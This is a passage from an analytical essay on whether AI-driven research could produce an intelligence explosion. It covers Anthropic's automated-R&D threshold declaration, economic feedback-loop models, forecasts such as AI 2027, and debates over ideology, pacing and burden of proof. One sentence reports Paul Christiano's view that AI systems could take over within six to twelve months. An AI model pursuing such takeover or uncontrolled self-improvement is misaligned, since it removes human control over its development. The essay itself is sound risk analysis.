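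METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate report published the same day, said that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's threshold by mid-July. Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing to the American securities regulator, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed from current models. On 9 November the company had said it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it wasn't certain, so the declaration is partly another forecast. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might have welcomed the news, but a company can also be sued for false statements in such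 a filing.

### Is the loop strong enough?

A doubled pace doesn't show that the process can keep itself going. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) works out what else would be needed for that. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Most defenders now use the term for something closer to the paper's "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

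They measure each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Two loops matter:

- Better software affects the next discovery directly. It may supply useful tools, or it may mean that the easy improvements are gone.
- Better software also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. To get the strength of this loop, you multiply its two elasticities.

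Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of discovery by more than 1% through the two loops combined. Suppose the improvement raises the rate by 0.4% directly. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate by 0.8%, which adds another 0.4%. The total is 0.8%, so growth slows down. If capability had twice as large an effect on discovery, the total would be 1.2%, and growth would speed up.

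Cunningham and colleagues then tried to put real numbers into the model. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports about their own work. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to 2.4 times the original productivity, and a 15% gain to 4 times. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

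This is the clearest test so far, because it gives a number that could fall on either side of a threshold. Both numbers are rough, however. The 9% relies on the same kind of self-report that proved wrong for the programmers in 2025, so the true figure may be lower. It also averages over a period when the return was rising, so the latest figure may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues say their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

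METR's later assessment isn't a fully independent check on this work, since Cunningham and Parker Whitfill contributed to both. The two don't conflict, because research can go twice as fast even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep speeding it up.

### Telling an explosion from extra labour

Suppose AI tools double the speed of research and then stop improving it. Ten years later, research would still run at double speed, roughly as if a company had hired a second staff of researchers. This would not be an intelligence explosion, which requires the faster research to produce tools that speed it up again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

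In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the chart of Anthropic's scores as a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. The record so far is consistent with either a single gain from coding agents or the first of many gains.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, whose growth depends on how many people each patient infects. His equivalent of that number is R = χa/σ, where a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a is 20%, half of it survives and the work becomes 8% harder, then R is 1.25 and gains build on one another. If only a third survives, R is about 0.83 and each gain leads to a smaller one.

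The formula for R doesn't include the amount of money or computing power. A rich company can therefore progress very fast with R below 1, while another can have R above 1 and seem to progress at an ordinary pace. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of an explosion. The time needed to build each new system also hides an explosion. With R at 1.5 and a development cycle of six months, the extra gain takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the company does.

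Three measurements would help to separate the two possibilities:

| What to measure | If AI only adds labour | If the feedback sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress with staff and computing power held constant | Rises and then stays level or falls | Keeps rising |
| Time between gains of equal size | Settles at a shorter interval | Keeps shortening over several generations of models |
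| Effect of each new model on research speed | Too small to offset harder problems | Large enough to more than offset them |

The first is difficult to measure because no leading company holds its computing power constant, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened if one had. The third would be easier. A company could give its newest model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams, keep the rest on the previous model for a few months, and compare what they achieve. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the effect was growing. But the experiment would slow down half the teams, which is probably why competing companies are reluctant to run it. Cunningham and colleagues ask only that companies publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances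 comes from AI.

Studying one company may not be enough to test the claim. Burtsev shows that several companies can each have R below 1 and together produce an explosion if they learn from one another. For example, if two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own and each gains 0.4 from the other's advances, the combined figure is 1.1.

Impressive results in other fields don't settle the matter either. Rodriguez mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check such proofs line by line, so they are good tests of ability and evidence against the view that machines could never do original mathematics. They show little about the feedback loop, because a proof about fluids doesn't make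 the next model better.

### What to look for in 2027

Some forecasters now give dates close enough to check. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extended Anthropic's index and expects Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But his forecast extends only two measurements, which are consistent with many other trends. If the share of research Claude leads rises by 25 points every six months, it will pass 50% in February 2027 and reach 100% about a year later. If it follows an S-curve that starts at 1%, it will already be above 90% in February 2027. It could also stall at 60% because the remaining tasks are harder.

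The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and moved its dates back by several years at the end of that year. In November 2026, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", an update by Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, moved them earlier again. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but each revision makes it harder to say which forecast to judge. The November one should count. If Anthropic and its rivals have automated most of their research by the end of 2027 and progress is still only about twice as fast as in 2025, the forecast will have failed, and the case for a strong feedback loop will be much weaker.

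## Where critics and defenders disagree

It may be clear by the end of 2027 whether AI companies have a strong feedback loop, but that won't settle whether belief in the Singularity works as an ideology. The two questions are separate, so their answers can combine in four ways. In the table, "the hypothesis" means the intelligence explosion, and a belief works as ideology if it supports unjust or unnecessary power (Geuss's functional ground).

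| | The belief works as ideology | The belief doesn't work as ideology |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is true | Amodei comes close | Yudkowsky |
| The hypothesis is false | Carrico | Naam comes close |

Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion and dismisses talk of "geek religion". Carrico thinks that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon and that promises about it serve the people who make them. Naam argues that the feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion, and does not address ideology. Amodei considers the danger serious enough to call for slower development. He also criticizes heads of AI companies for talking like prophets, but he would be unlikely to call his own company's power unjust.

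People can exploit a true belief as easily as a false one. The First World War was real, for example, and the American government used it to silence the socialist Eugene Debs. In 1918 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for a speech against the war.

Proof that belief in the Singularity works as ideology could even raise the estimated chance of an intelligence explosion. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 70% chance that the belief works as ideology, partly by attracting money to AI companies. Suppose also that the chance of an explosion is 40% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, because companies would then spend less. The overall chance of an explosion is 31%. Proving that the belief works as ideology would raise that to 40%.

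In many exchanges, therefore, the two sides don't contradict each other. In a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky grants that somebody ought to worry about what the public thinks of AI. But he calls it a "sheerly factual question" whether an intelligence explosion is possible and probable, and says the popular arguments don't matter for answering it. He compares them to the wellness author Deepak Chopra's books on quantum mechanics, which you would learn nothing about physics from even if they outsold every physicist's. Carrico could agree with all of this, because his subject is popular writing.

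Eden's complaint about critics who attack film plots doesn't apply to a critic who studies what those films have led people to believe. Eden also reports that nobody at the conference sessions he organised in 2009 and 2010 argued for ignoring the risks of AI, but people who thought the subject worthless probably didn't attend.

### Are the disputes philosophical?

Fisher and Severini argue that even disputes about the hypothesis itself are mainly philosophical. They contrast transformationalists with sceptics and divide both groups into weak and strong versions. Weak sceptics such as Modis make long-term forecasts, but with different models. Strong sceptics think that such forecasts are meaningless, or much less important than short-term ones. Strong sceptics include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to estimate the effects of AI more than ten years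 ahead.

Fisher and Severini say that the camps divide over three questions, and that science can't prove the answer to any of them:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
- How far ahead can people reasonably predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, keep a steady pace or slow down?

Fisher and Severini mention Hinton's remark that he worries about AI because he is "mildly depressed". But Hinton was explaining why experts disagree about whether AI will do good or harm, and Fisher and Severini set that question aside.

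Part of the first question is philosophical, because no test of a machine's behaviour could refute Searle's objection that the machine might not understand anything. But Chalmers's argument depends only on the behaviour, which people can test. Fisher and Severini suggest that machines may never overcome the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts matter to a task without checking an endless list of them. Yet an agent that repairs a large program has to find the few relevant files among thousands, and engineers can count how often it succeeds.

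They also quote Acemoglu's argument that when AI systems lack good information about the desired outcome, they learn from what people do and so won't do better than people. This is plausible for management, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was good. The argument is weaker for mathematics, where a computer can check a system's answers, so the system no longer depends on human examples.

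The second question matters less now because the forecast dates are closer. When Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted the Singularity was forty years away. People now argue about whether AI will automate most AI research in 2027 or 2028, well within Acemoglu's ten-year period.

On the third question, Fisher and Severini imagine three possible worlds. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, advances steadily if the two keep pace, and approaches a Singularity if innovations grow faster. They treat which of these worlds we live in as a matter of belief. That seems right for technology as a whole, since nobody knows how to add up all its bottlenecks.

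In the narrower field of AI research, people can replace the belief with an estimate. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key issue as returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, now estimates that this loop of self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each gain in capability would have to raise research productivity by about 1.7 times as much as it does. The two estimates come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but better data could show that either is wrong.

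Fisher and Severini also misread one of the measurements they cite. They say that research productivity may be halving every thirteen years, whereas transformationalists would expect it to double. But an explosion doesn't require productivity to rise, because the returns to research already account for ideas getting harder to find.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has only one dimension, which would let us rank any two agents, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. If one system writes better programs than another but designs worse experiments, neither is more intelligent unless somebody decides how much each ability counts.

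Chollet went further in the 2017 essay that Yudkowsky was answering. He argued that no intelligence is truly general, because every mind is adapted to particular problems and relies on the tools and culture around it, so a brilliant machine working alone would achieve little. He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, and that it needs ever more effort to keep up the same progress. Yudkowsky replied that many people would call intelligence the "Human Superpower", whatever they think about an intelligence explosion. Even without an exact scale of intelligence, we can see that people outperform chimpanzees at almost every kind of problem.

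Defenders don't need a single scale of intelligence either, because they can compare a machine with the best people one field at a time. But they then have to overcome Chalmers's correlation obstacle by showing that a machine that gets better at AI research will also get better at medicine or politics.

Hardly anyone claims that intelligence could grow without limit, and even Kurzweil accepts that physics limits it. The main disagreement is about how useful intelligence far beyond ours would be. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, observed earlier in 2026 that people still drove to work and collected their pay much as before, although AI was already superhuman in some ways. This may be because intelligence has diminishing returns once other things are scarce, or because people take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Little would change in the first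 few years in either case, so we can't tell from those years which explanation is right.

### A position outside both camps

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will adapt to AI over decades, whatever happens in the laboratories. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

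Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divides the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. A better model can't remove limits like these, because they lie outside the model.

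Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They predict that AI's effects will be slow even if progress in the laboratory is rapid, so evidence that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast doesn't count against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that outside bottlenecks slow the use of AI is good for hospitals and courts, but weaker for AI research itself. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training, without selling a product or waiting for a law to change. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that outside bottlenecks also limit how fast people can build powerful systems. That may be true, but it depends on how much computing power the research needs, which economists are already trying to work out.

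Narayanan has since become more cautious on this point. The guide says the framework would hold even if AI systems improved themselves. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His view is now easier to test, because he has named something that would count against it.

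*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. An invasive plant also spreads gradually at first. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk tells Narayanan that he still finds a change on the scale of electricity fairly abnormal. This objection is mostly about the word "normal", because Narayanan agrees that the changes will be large.

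Critics and defenders can easily end up arguing about different claims, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections. They think good forecasters are already close to the limit that chance places on accuracy, whereas in chess more calculation keeps producing better moves. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think our brains are near the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind a team with computers and polling data, and Alexander was writing about the unaided brain, so they could both be right. A forecasting contest between AI systems and well-equipped teams would test the original prediction.

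### Who decides the pace?

Critics say people decide how technology develops, while some defenders write as if it followed a logic of its own. Fisher and Severini find both ideas in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. He sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes attributes it to demand, costs and the incentives of the people in charge. The second explanation is better because it identifies what would have to change for the growth to stop.

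Vinge's argument from competition is of this second kind. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote in 1993. He thought that even governments in deadly fear of it would carry on, because a ban would only let somebody else get there first. Replying that people have a choice doesn't answer him, because his argument turns on whether rivals can agree to stop and can check that the others have stopped.

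Some historical evidence supports each side. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 many countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its own programme. So a powerful country can give up a weapon, but its rivals may cheat if nobody inspects them.

Defenders who ask governments to set the pace of AI accept the critics' point that the pace is a choice. Amodei accepts it, as do Chan and colleagues, who ask for the means to slow an explosion. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but writes that it will take longer if companies or governments limit progress. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who used to predict a slow takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until safety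 and security are much better, which assumes that people can control the pace. They all still disagree with Carrico about what will happen if nobody acts.

Others agree that the pace is a choice but would choose a different pace. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, supports laws that keep people in control of how companies develop AI. He worries that fear of self-improvement will lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, even though researchers have used it this way for years. His employer would benefit from lighter rules, but it is useful to distinguish between using AI to speed up research and letting it decide what to build.

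Smith doubts that choosing the pace would achieve much. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November 2026, he makes two arguments:

1. If an explosion is possible, it will start when AI reaches some level of ability. Halving the pace would only delay that from 2032 to 2037, say, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt could prevent it, and like Vinge he thinks a halt is impossible, though he thinks a frightened world could manage a slowdown. Once the explosion began, research on making AI safe would fall behind at once.
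2. It isn't obvious that an explosion would be more dangerous than the progress we already have, or even that we could tell them apart. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an explosion. At this rate AI will look like a god within our lifetimes anyway.

Smith's arithmetic is right for a slowdown that ends when the explosion begins. But the limits on capability growth that Chan and colleagues propose could also apply during an explosion. They would be very hard to enforce, but if they worked, they would slow the explosion as well as delay it.

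His two arguments also conflict. He says that slowing down might help safety researchers keep up if progress is steady, but not if it is explosive. If we couldn't tell an explosion from steady progress, safety researchers should have about the same chance of keeping up in both cases.

Smith's position is unusual because he expects AI to change almost everything but is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, and he thinks the argument over it matters less than both sides believe. That last point is a good reason to prepare for very capable AI without waiting to settle the argument.

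### The burden of proof

Fisher and Severini say that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof, because to show that AGI is coming soon they have to argue for three claims: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will go on following much the same process, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Even if the claims were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 34%. Kurzweil's argument depends on all three, but Good's depends only on the first and on a strong enough feedback loop in AI research.

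Müller says that someone may find the arguments against the Singularity convincing and still have a significant chance of being wrong. He thinks the subject deserves discussion even if the Singularity is very unlikely to happen, because the consequences would be so great.

These positions are compatible, because Fisher and Severini are writing about what to believe and Müller is writing about what to discuss. People can have good reason to pay for a precaution against a disaster they don't expect. If a disaster would cost a trillion dollars and has a 1% chance of happening, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk is worth up to a billion dollars.

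If the possible loss is infinite, this reasoning would justify any precaution, even when the chance of that loss is absurdly small. Precautions can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because they could aggravate ordinary problems such as inequality. For example, a government that allowed only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI might give them enormous power over everyone else.

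The burden of proof should therefore depend on what someone proposes. Müller's case for discussion needs very little evidence, and so does a rule that companies must report how much of their research AI does. A worldwide halt would cost a great deal, so it needs much stronger evidence. People who oppose even the modest measures also have to show that the risk is negligible or that the measures wouldn't work.

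The two sides are closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. thezvi says a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't come in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to build society's ability to cope with surprises. They were also working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement about what the two groups agree on.

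### The competition for attention

Müller reports that opponents would rather have an ethics for the "small" problems of existing AI than a "big ethics" of human extinction. They have a good practical argument, because parliaments have limited time for debate and regulators have limited staff. If a regulator with 100 staff moves 20 of them to extinction risks, only 80 remain for problems such as unfair hiring software.

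Defenders can answer that alarm about extinction may lead the regulator to hire more staff. If it grows to 130 staff and assigns 25 of them to extinction risks, it has 105 left for everything else, more than it started with. Some work also serves both purposes, since inspectors who can examine a company's models can look for bias as well as dangerous abilities.

The best evidence so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which warnings of extinction didn't make people less worried about present harms. People were already much more worried about those harms than about extinction. The warnings were news headlines, so an occasional alarming headline probably doesn't distract the public from them. The experiments couldn't test the effect of years of such coverage.

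It is harder to find out how governments and foundations divide their budgets. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on safety tests of the largest models and told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms in housing and the courts. It shows that officials can address both kinds of risk in one document, but not that they gave present harms as much time as they otherwise would have. Researchers could compare how agencies and foundations divided their staff and grants before and after the extinction warnings of 2023. They would have to look at total budgets as well as shares, because a smaller share of a larger budget can still pay for more work.
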